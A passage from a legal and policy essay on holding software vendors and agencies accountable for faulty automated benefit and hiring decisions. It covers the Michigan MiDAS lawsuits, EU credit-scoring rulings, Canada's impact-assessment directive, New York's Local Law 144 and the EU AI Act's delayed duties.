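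A plaintiff must first show that the contractor's conduct counts as state action. In a January 2022 order in the Michigan case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described two main ways to do this. The first is to show that the company performs a function traditionally reserved to government. Courts interpret this narrowly, with examples such as holding elections and running a company-owned town. The second is to show entanglement, which may exist if the government compelled or strongly encouraged the company's conduct, or if the two worked so closely on the challenged activity that a court cannot easily separate them.

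A government contract alone does not subject a company to due process duties. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed employees, although nearly all its money came from public contracts.

Lawson ruled in 2018 that the claims of state action against CSG and FAST could proceed, and he reached the same conclusion in 2022, after the parties had gathered evidence. Both companies' employees had worked alongside agency staff and used state email addresses, and a state manager had acted as their "dotted line supervisor". CSG also led teams that included state employees. Lawson concluded that the companies were entwined with the agency in developing the system the plaintiffs challenged.

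This reasoning suited MiDAS, but it makes liability depend partly on where the vendor does its work. A vendor could write the same calculation on its own premises, deliver it as a finished product and have a better defence, though the claimant would lose just as much. The test would be even harder to meet against a company whose language model an agency uses over the internet, if the company knows nothing about the agency's decisions.

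### Seven years in court

Cahoo and other claimants sued in March 2017, and the agency's officials were the first to appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, let the due process claim continue. The plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits and taken money without proper notice or a prior hearing. The court thought any reasonable official would have known this was unlawful, since *Goldberg* and similar cases applied whether a computer or a person made the decision.

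In 2020, Lawson refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, leaving five people with individual claims. That December, he also rejected the contractors' argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury traceable to the defendant. He found that the plaintiffs' injuries could be traced to FAST's work. CSG was a closer call because advice alone would not have been enough, but it had gone on to manage the project.

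To establish standing, the plaintiffs had to show only a loose connection between their injuries and the contractors' work, but they still had to meet section 1983's stricter test for causation. In March 2021, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan asked whether the harm would have occurred without each company's work, and whether the company could have foreseen it.

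Lawson found enough evidence against CSG on both points. The agency had hired CSG for its expertise, so CSG could expect officials to follow its recommendations on automation and income spreading. FAST had a better argument, because it may have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had built the system, joined the meetings where the parties developed it, and agreed to share some responsibility for legal compliance. Lawson therefore left the question of FAST's responsibility to a jury.

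FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Lawson held that this defence protects people who rely on a law that later changes, and that Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. He rejected the rest of the argument as a "just following orders" defence. He repeated the appeals court's 2019 observation that "MiDAS did not create itself" in response to FAST's claim that software was not a person anyone could sue.

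The ruling meant that the claims against both contractors were strong enough to go to trial. It did not find either contractor liable. Lawson dismissed one of the five plaintiffs, Hyon Pak, because the evidence showed that he had not suffered a constitutional injury.

Two agency supervisors appealed again and won in the Sixth Circuit's June 2023 decision, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The judges emphasised how much the case had changed since the original complaint, which covered people whose benefits stopped while they still needed them. The four remaining plaintiffs had already finished claiming benefits, and the agency had sent them notices months or years before it took any money. No earlier decision clearly established that this procedure was unlawful, so the supervisors had qualified immunity. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and the claims against CSG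 and FAST remained pending.

Those claims never reached a jury. Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reported in January 2024 that the plaintiffs had dropped the case that week. In return they received $180,000, an average of $45,000 each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would clearly have won at trial. FAST's side also said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company was not responsible for any of the alleged harm.

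A settlement does not establish who was right. Lawson's rulings show that a due process claim against a software vendor can get as far as trial, but other judges do not have to follow them. The process was also slow, with the companies paying more than eight years after the agency switched off its automatic fraud findings.

### What the other lawsuits achieved

Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency itself in Michigan state court in 2015. Legal News reports that in April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022, the court held that the plaintiffs could seek damages for violations of the state constitution. The state agreed to settle for $20 million that October.

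A judge gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people shared the money, an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees. They were a small fraction of those accused. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 decision had reduced the number of people eligible.

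Another federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, named agency officials and mainly sought to change the agency's practices. In the settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Bridge Michigan reports that the state also agreed to end income spreading.

| Lawsuit | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zynda* | Agency officials | Suspended collection, a review of fraud findings and an end to income spreading |
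| *Bauserman* | The agency | $20 million for just over 3,000 people |
| *Cahoo* | Contractors and agency staff | Immunity for two supervisors; a reported $180,000 for four people from the contractor claims |

*Zynda*, the lawsuit against officials, probably helped the most people, because the agency had the records and the power to reverse many findings at once. That weakens the case for concentrating on vendors, though *Zynda* did not make either contractor explain its work or stop selling similar designs elsewhere.

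### Should every such vendor count as the state?

Crawford and Schultz, who had earlier proposed due process for private predictions, argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts should treat developers as state actors when their AI systems directly influence government decisions. Their reason was that when people challenged automated decisions, agencies often said they could not explain or correct the systems they had bought, while the vendors had no direct duty to the people affected.

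The argument for extending due process duties to vendors relies on existing tests for state action. A vendor whose system decides who receives benefits is doing part of the government's work, unlike a company that supplies desks. The vendor and agency may also design the decision process together. Under this approach, it would matter much less whether the vendor's employees formally worked for the state.

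The Supreme Court has been moving in a different direction. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held that a private organisation running New York's public-access television channels was not a state actor and stressed that very few functions count as traditionally and exclusively governmental. Agencies have always been able to buy tools for their work, so a court could accept that deciding benefit claims is a government function but deny that writing software is one.

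Holding FAST liable also raises a problem of fairness, because FAST did not choose the rule that silence meant fraud. Evidence in *Cahoo* showed that the agency had adopted the rule before it began working with the company. If following a customer's unlawful instructions creates liability, vendors will have to check the law for themselves. That is reasonable for a company that builds a fraud system to order and promises that it will comply with the law, but much less so for makers of spreadsheets or general-purpose language models, whose products can also "directly influence" a decision.

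A narrower rule could cover companies that configure a system for a particular government decision and know, or should know, how the agency will use it. FAST and CSG would both qualify. Vendors might charge more or decline some contracts, but an agency should probably be wary of a company that would build a fraud detector only if it never had to defend the design. Claimants would still have to find lawyers and prove their cases, and few may get that far, since only four people were left in *Cahoo*.

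### Secret scores in Houston

Claimants can sometimes affect a vendor without suing it. Houston's school district used software from SAS Institute, another of the original defendants in *Cahoo*, to rate its teachers. The software estimated how much each teacher had contributed to students' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see it, and the district did not check the scores.

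The teachers' union sued the district. The union's expert had limited access to the software and could not reproduce the scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the due process claim could go to trial, because a teacher who could not check her score had no meaningful way to challenge a mistake. A typing error or a fault in the code could have made her score wrong without her being able to tell.

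The judge didn't think this gave teachers a right to SAS's secrets. He reasoned that if a public body makes such important decisions with a secret method that denies people due process, the remedy is to stop using the method that way. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores couldn't be verified.

This gives vendors a commercial reason to be more open, since a public body cannot safely use a system it cannot explain. It also avoids the state action problem, because a school district is part of the government. But SAS did not have to explain any score or compensate any teacher, and another district could keep using the software until its own teachers sued.

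### When producing a score is itself a decision

European data protection law can place duties on a company that supplies information to the decision-maker. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

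In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have a right to information from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but no such right against the scoring company, which did.

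The ruling makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind a person who formally approves it. It also applies the restrictions on solely automated decisions, and the accompanying safeguards, to the company that produced the score. The case concerned private contracts, but a similar argument could apply when a public body relies heavily on an outside fraud score.

The Court ruled on the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach that result. Sending her a complicated formula would not satisfy this duty. It might be enough to tell her how different personal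 data would have changed the outcome.

For the claimant with the $400 problem, such an explanation could be very short: "If our records had shown that you earned all your wages in January, the system would not have flagged you."

The company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's right to an explanation. National law cannot let trade secrecy override that right in every case. This procedure is a better compromise than Houston's because somebody outside the company examines the secret while the person's case is still open.

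These rulings would not necessarily apply to a company like FAST. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA was a controller because it ran its own scoring business. A vendor that handles data only on an agency's instructions is usually a "processor", and a company that sells software and never handles the data may be neither. In those cases, the agency owes the claimant an explanation and may have to get it from the vendor.

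### What an agency can write into a contract

The agency can make sure of that answer before it buys. An agency that wants to be able to explain its decisions needs at least three things from a vendor:

- **Audit access.** The agency, its auditors and a court can inspect the design and run their own test cases, under a confidentiality order if necessary.
- **Versioned records.** The vendor keeps every version of the rules and software, and each decision is linked to the version that produced it. In Arkansas, this could have helped to reveal much earlier that the installed software left out diabetes.
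- **Shared liability.** The vendor pays part of the cost of finding and correcting errors that its work caused, including errors in cases where nobody appealed.

Public buyers in Europe can take some of this from model clauses for buying AI, which a network supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses cover technical documentation, record-keeping and audits. They are voluntary and, by design, leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract, though those terms do most to determine whether a vendor loses money when its system is wrong.

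In the Michigan contract, FAST had agreed that its templates would meet legal requirements for delivery, and Lawson used this as evidence that FAST shared responsibility. However, FAST made that promise to the agency, and American courts usually assume that members of the public cannot enforce a government contract unless it clearly gives them that right. The agency could enforce the contract, but it would have had difficulty blaming FAST for faulty logic trees that the agency itself had written.

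A contract could expressly allow people harmed by a breach to sue the vendor. Vendors would resist or raise their prices, and small companies might not be able to get insurance. A less drastic term would require the vendor to answer a tribunal's questions directly. The vendor would then be accountable to a body outside the agency, even if the agency preferred not to ask questions itself.

### Paying a company to refuse

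The way an agency pays a vendor can undermine all these terms. In January 2026, the US government began a six-year trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), in which technology companies use AI and other tools to help decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules. The trial covers traditional Medicare, but not the privately run Medicare Advantage plans, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before payment.

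The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary treatment. Medicare has a good reason to do this, since some of the treatments, such as expensive skin substitutes, have attracted fraud and waste. But a company may also profit from refusing treatment that a patient needs. The programme started even though members of Congress from both parties objected and a House committee voted in September 2025 to deny it funding.

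Under WISeR, only a qualified clinician can refuse a request, doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like, and the companies' pay depends partly on quality measures. How well these safeguards work depends largely on whether someone notices a wrongful refusal.

Suppose, in a much simplified version with invented figures, that a company earns $300 for each refusal. If someone reverses the refusal, it loses the fee and pays a penalty. On average, a wrongful refusal earns the company

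(1 − chance of reversal) × $300 − chance of reversal × penalty.

| Chance of reversal | Penalty needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 |
| 50% | $300 |
| 100% | $0 |

If only one wrongful refusal in ten is reversed, the penalty must be nine times the fee to stop the company from profiting from mistakes. Few vendors would sign such a contract. A random audit is more practical. If auditors find that 8% of a sample of refusals were wrong, the agency can take back the fees for 8% of all refusals, including those that nobody challenged. The company then no longer profits when patients give up. Paying it a fixed amount for each accurate review would be simpler still, though this would somewhat weaken the company's incentive to save Medicare money.

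### Defective software and a lost benefit

A claimant in Europe may soon be able to sue some software developers without a contract or a constitutional claim. EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

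The directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A claimant who wrongly loses nine weeks of benefit has suffered a purely financial loss. According to the directive's preamble, purely financial loss, discrimination and violations of privacy do not by themselves make the developer liable.

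The result could be different if the accusation made her ill. If a doctor diagnosed depression and she could prove that defective software had caused it, she could claim for the illness and for resulting financial losses, such as pay for missed work. She probably still couldn't claim for the benefit itself, because she lost it before she became ill. She would also have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a standard that is awkward to apply to a program that calculates wages. This kind of claim would better suit a patient injured because software wrongly rejected an urgent treatment.

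The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove claims based on a developer's fault, including some discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after finding no prospect of agreement. People who lose only money must therefore rely on national liability law, which varies between countries, or pursue the agency that made the decision.

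## Do organisations obey binding procedural rules?

A claimant who cannot sue a software vendor depends on the vendor and the agency acting properly before she loses any money. Several governments have written rules to make them do so. An agency may have to complete an impact assessment before it uses a system, list the system in a public register or explain each refusal. An organisation cannot simply decline these duties, which makes them look stronger than ethical principles, but it often decides for itself whether a rule applies to a particular system and what counts as obeying it.

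### How organisations come to define the law

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how a binding rule can lose its force. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but gave them little guidance on how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman studied how 346 organisations responded. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. These showed courts and employees that the organisation took the law seriously, but often left managers free to hire much as before.

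*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Legislators ban or require something in vague terms.
2. Organisations respond with visible structures, such as a written policy, a training course or a complaints office.
3. Their lawyers and personnel managers start to treat the law as a management matter. A complaint about discrimination, for example, becomes a conflict between two employees.
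4. The structures spread until most large organisations have them, and people come to think that having them is what the law requires.
5. Judges accept them as evidence of compliance without checking whether they work.

This is symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt the form of a rule and then define what it means. Edelman and colleagues found support for the last step in 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, in which judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' structures without examining whether they were adequate. Edelman did not think the structures were always useless. A complaints office with a budget and a determined head can protect people, but a judge cannot tell whether it does from its existence alone.

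Ari Waldman applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He found that companies responded to privacy laws with policies, privacy officers and impact assessments, and that many of these measures had become mere checklists. Facebook's case shows how little such paperwork can reveal. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to pay for regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's controls were working effectively, even though the company had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

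The same process could affect rules on algorithms. The terms "high-risk" and "meaningful explanation" are at least as vague as "discrimination" was in 1964, and an organisation can complete an impact assessment without changing anything else it does.

### Canada's 106 questions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. These systems include software that follows rules written by people, so the directive would cover the division by thirteen in the invented case. Systems developed or bought before April 2020 are generally exempt until they change significantly.

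Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover, for example, the type of decision, the data and how reversible the effects are. Each answer to these questions adds points, and the raw impact score is the total as a share of the maximum. The mitigation questions cover safeguards such as consultation, data testing and an audit trail. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw score by 15%.

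The final score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Outside review | Explanation of a refusal | Who may make the final decision? | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | General information, for example on a website | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert review | On request | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert review | With every refusal | A person | Head of the department |
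| IV | 76–100% | At least two expert reviews | With every refusal | A person | Treasury Board |

The 80% threshold can determine whether an official has to review a decision. Suppose a fraud detector has a raw score of 58%. With 79% of the mitigation points, it stays at level III, and an official has to make the final decision. With 80%, the score falls to 49.3%, and the software may stop someone's benefits by itself. It makes sense to reward safeguards, but this rule lets a department avoid human review by promising enough other safeguards.

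The department also answers the questions about its own system. It can earn points for having a process to test its data, whether or not the test finds anything. A team could answer all 106 questions truthfully and still divide quarterly wages by thirteen. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that outside review is compulsory from level II upwards. This gives someone else a chance to spot the mistake, although the department arranges the review.

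Departments have published few assessments. In April 2024, when the government's portal held 18 assessments, the researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues released a register of 303 automated tools in use across the federal government. Departments have since published more assessments. The government's own register, launched in November 2025, lists more than 400 AI systems.

Many of the 303 tools did not help to decide anything about a person, and others were too old to be covered, so it would be wrong to conclude that 94% of departments' tools broke the rules. But outsiders can't calculate the rate of compliance, because each department decides whether its tools fall under the directive. Canada's immigration department, for example, uses software called Chinook to display visa applications in bulk and help officers draft their notes. It has treated Chinook as an office aid that makes no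 decisions. Immigration lawyers argue that the way Chinook presents hundreds of files to an officer can affect how many she refuses.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, prepared for consultation, lists some of these weaknesses, including problems with scope, peer review and the timing of publication. Later amendments extended the directive to services for the government's own staff, such as hiring, and required departments to publish their peer reviews or a summary before launch. The directive is still an internal policy, with no fines and no independent regulator. Someone who loses a benefit can ask a court to review the decision, but would rely mostly on ordinary administrative law.

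### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies mainly to private employers and carries financial penalties. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

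The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which AI Audits USA explains is each group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most successful group. If a tool puts forward 40% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. American employment lawyers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish 0.6 and continue to use the tool.

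Under the city's rules, the law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone it has done so.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The rest may have broken the law, but some may not have used covered tools, and others may have decided that theirs were exempt. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the employers had been using covered tools, but 9% if 200 had. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or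 breaking the law.

Job seekers are in an even worse position than the students, who knew what to look for. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, job seekers can't be expected to find the notices and audits or use them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA notes that the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. The auditors also found that the city relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls.

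It isn't surprising that so few people complained, since a rejected candidate would first have to suspect that software had scored her, know that the law required an audit, and find out that the employer had not published one. Enforcement was weakest against employers that had ignored the law completely. According to 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reposted the Comptroller's announcement, the city had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

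Penalties that look substantial can be small in practice if the city misses most breaches. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) puts the fines at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If all 17 possible breaches were real and the city had noticed only one, a $1,500 fine would cost employers an average of $88 per breach. An employer with an embarrassing impact ratio might rationally risk a fine rather than publish the figure, which could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination.

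Edelman's theory fits this law well. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had left key terms so unclear that auditors, vendors and employers decided for themselves how it would work in practice, in ways that failed to protect applicants. There was no agreement even on who counted as a proper auditor.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The city has a similar problem with its own software because it relies on agencies to say which AI tools they use, though its March 2026 annual list included a record number (City & State, 2026).

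### What Europe requires, and when

The EU's AI Act is much more demanding, but most of the duties that would help a benefits claimant do not apply yet. Annex III of the Act lists many of the uses it classes as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits.

A "provider" under the Act is roughly what this subject's other literature calls a developer. The provider of a high-risk system must:

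- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- use suitable data and check it for bias;
- keep technical documentation, and build the system so that it records events automatically;
- give deployers clear instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and override it;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state what it is;
- monitor the system after selling it, correct faults and report serious incidents.

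For most systems in Annex III, the provider itself checks that it has met these requirements before putting the system on sale.

A public body that uses such a system must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and register its use in an EU database. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

A public body must also assess the system's likely impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duty also covers private companies that provide public services, as well as deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life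 and health insurance.

The agency sends the results to a national authority but does not need its approval. In similar cases, the agency can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. That saves work, but a provider could write one polished assessment and supply it to every agency that buys the product, which would make symbolic compliance easy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties just before they were due to apply. For systems in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

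| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | In force since February 2025; weakened in July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
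| Providers' duties for high-risk systems in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Deployers' oversight, logs and notices | From 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation of a decision | Arguably since 2 August 2026 |

The last entry is uncertain. Article 86, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August.

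But the article that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has a right to an explanation before then. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could easily have said so if they had wanted to postpone that right. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court may have to choose.

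Even a claimant who won that argument might gain little because, as AlgoSoc points out, Article 86 matters only where data protection law doesn't already give a right to an explanation. The ruling against the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria shows that this existing right can be substantial. Article 86 would add most where an official really makes the decision but relies partly on an AI system.

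### A long wait for public bodies

Public bodies may have much longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the new rules begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The 2030 deadline covers only these existing systems, although Cooley, another law firm, applies it to public authorities' high-risk systems generally.

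An agency that starts using a fraud detector in November 2027 can therefore run it for another 33 months before most of these duties apply, while one that starts using a newly developed detector in January 2028 has to comply immediately. According to the Omnibus, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an old design to new agencies. This gives agencies and vendors a reason to rush untested systems into use before the deadline.

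The EU had a practical reason for the delay, as the official technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

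Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed this problem without fixing it. She may be right about the cost to a small company. For public benefits, though, the rights impact assessment requires little beyond what a careful agency would want to know before cutting off someone's income.

### Gaps that will remain after 2027

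The Act leaves some important decisions to the provider, including whether a system listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets* reports that the European Commission's examples of exempt uses include transcribing interviews and routing files to a person. A tool that ranks candidates or identifies signs of risk would probably not qualify, and systems that profile people generally can't use the exemption.

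New York's employers can exempt themselves without telling anyone, but an EU provider that exempts itself has to write down its assessment and register the system. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but legislators kept a simpler version that no longer includes a short summary of the provider's reasons. The public will be able to see which exception a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

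A larger gap is that the EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that just carries out rules people have written. The Act would therefore probably not cover the $400 calculation, Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's logic trees, which caused some of the worst failures in public benefits. Canada's directive would have covered them.

Penalties are uneven too. Providers that break their main duties and deployers that break their general duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. These fines do not cover the rights impact assessment or the right to an explanation, so penalties for breaching those depend on each country's own rules. Each country also decides how far it can fine its public authorities.

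### Washington, Denver and London

In March 2024, the White House budget office under Biden issued a memorandum giving US federal agencies until December to test and monitor AI that affected people's rights or safety, assess its impact, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies placed 351 of their 2,133 reported AI uses in this category and obtained extensions of up to a year for more than half of those 351 uses (206).

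The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with one that covers "high-impact" AI. It kept requirements for testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals, and gave agencies until April 2026 to meet them or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact, or waive a requirement. The agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. This is better than an unreported exemption, but the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. The memoranda also don't bind state agencies, which run unemployment insurance, so they would not have helped the claimant with the $400 problem.

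Colorado's AI law of 2024 went further than any of these memoranda, since it covered private companies as well as government services. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, and it gave people a right to an explanation and an appeal. A company that followed the statute's procedures would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. That comes close to writing Edelman's last step into law, although the state's attorney general could rebut the presumption. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the start of these duties from February to June 2026.

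The British government has a less demanding requirement. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes what the tool does, how staff use it and what the risks are. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported that no department had published one since the requirement began. Departments released a batch in December, and in January 2025 a parliamentary committee counted 33 records, which it thought was still far too few. The requirement is a policy with no statutory penalty, but the batch released after the *Guardian*'s report suggests that publicity can have an effect.

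### Scope, inspection and penalties

Supporters of binding rules can reasonably reply that most of the regimes with this poor record were hardly binding. The organisation with the duty decided whether the rule applied, few people inspected its work, and breaking the rule had few consequences. If so, the right conclusion is that governments should write stronger rules.

| Rules | Who first decides whether they apply? | Who can check? | What can follow a breach? |
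|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | Treasury Board Secretariat | Internal management measures |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The city, mostly after complaints | Daily fines |
| EU AI Act, once fully in force | The provider, which must register an exemption | National authorities | Fines for companies; for public bodies, it depends on the country |
| US memorandum of 2025 | The agency | White House budget office | The agency should stop using the system |
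| UK transparency records | The department | Central government and parliament | Criticism |

The table supports the reply, but not very strongly. The organisation makes the first decision about scope in every row, so these cases can't show what would happen if somebody else made it. They also don't include a long-running regime for algorithms with regular inspections and penalties that agencies fear. Local Law 144 does show that penalties achieve little when the enforcer misses most of the possible breaches.

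Better evidence on inspection comes from workplace safety. California safety officials randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Inspections with possible fines therefore changed employers' conduct as well as their records.

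An inspector of algorithms would have a harder job than a factory inspector. A missing machine guard is visible, and an injured worker usually knows she has had an accident. But someone wrongly flagged by a fraud detector may believe she filled in a form incorrectly, so the inspector would have to look for errors that nobody has reported.

Fining public bodies also has limits. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a fraud blacklist. The authority is an independent regulator that could investigate and punish a government agency, which none of the officials responsible for Canada's directive can do. But the fines came years after the harm, one part of the state paid another, and individual officials lost nothing. An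 order to stop using the system would probably worry an agency more than a fine, especially if it came early.

Edelman's theory presents a harder problem for supporters of stronger rules, because inspectors can also mistake documents for compliance. PwC had access to Facebook and still approved its controls. An inspector who only checks that an agency has completed a rights impact assessment will reward whoever writes the best assessment. To avoid this, she could run her own test cases through the system. A case with uneven earnings would expose the division by thirteen in a few minutes. She could also check a random sample of decisions and a sample of the tools that agencies have classed as exempt.

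Breaches of even a weak procedural rule are easier to identify than breaches of a principle. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 possible breaches because Local Law 144 requires particular documents from particular employers. An auditor with only a principle of "fairness" to apply would have found it much harder to say which companies had fallen short, and the city could have disputed every example. The Comptroller could put a definite count to city officials, who then promised changes.

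The EU may eventually provide a better test of penalties. If some countries allow regulators to fine public bodies for skipping their rights impact assessments and others don't, researchers could compare how many agencies complete the assessments and how many wrong decisions their systems make. The researchers would need error rates from before the rules begin, so agencies would have to start measuring errors before December 2027.
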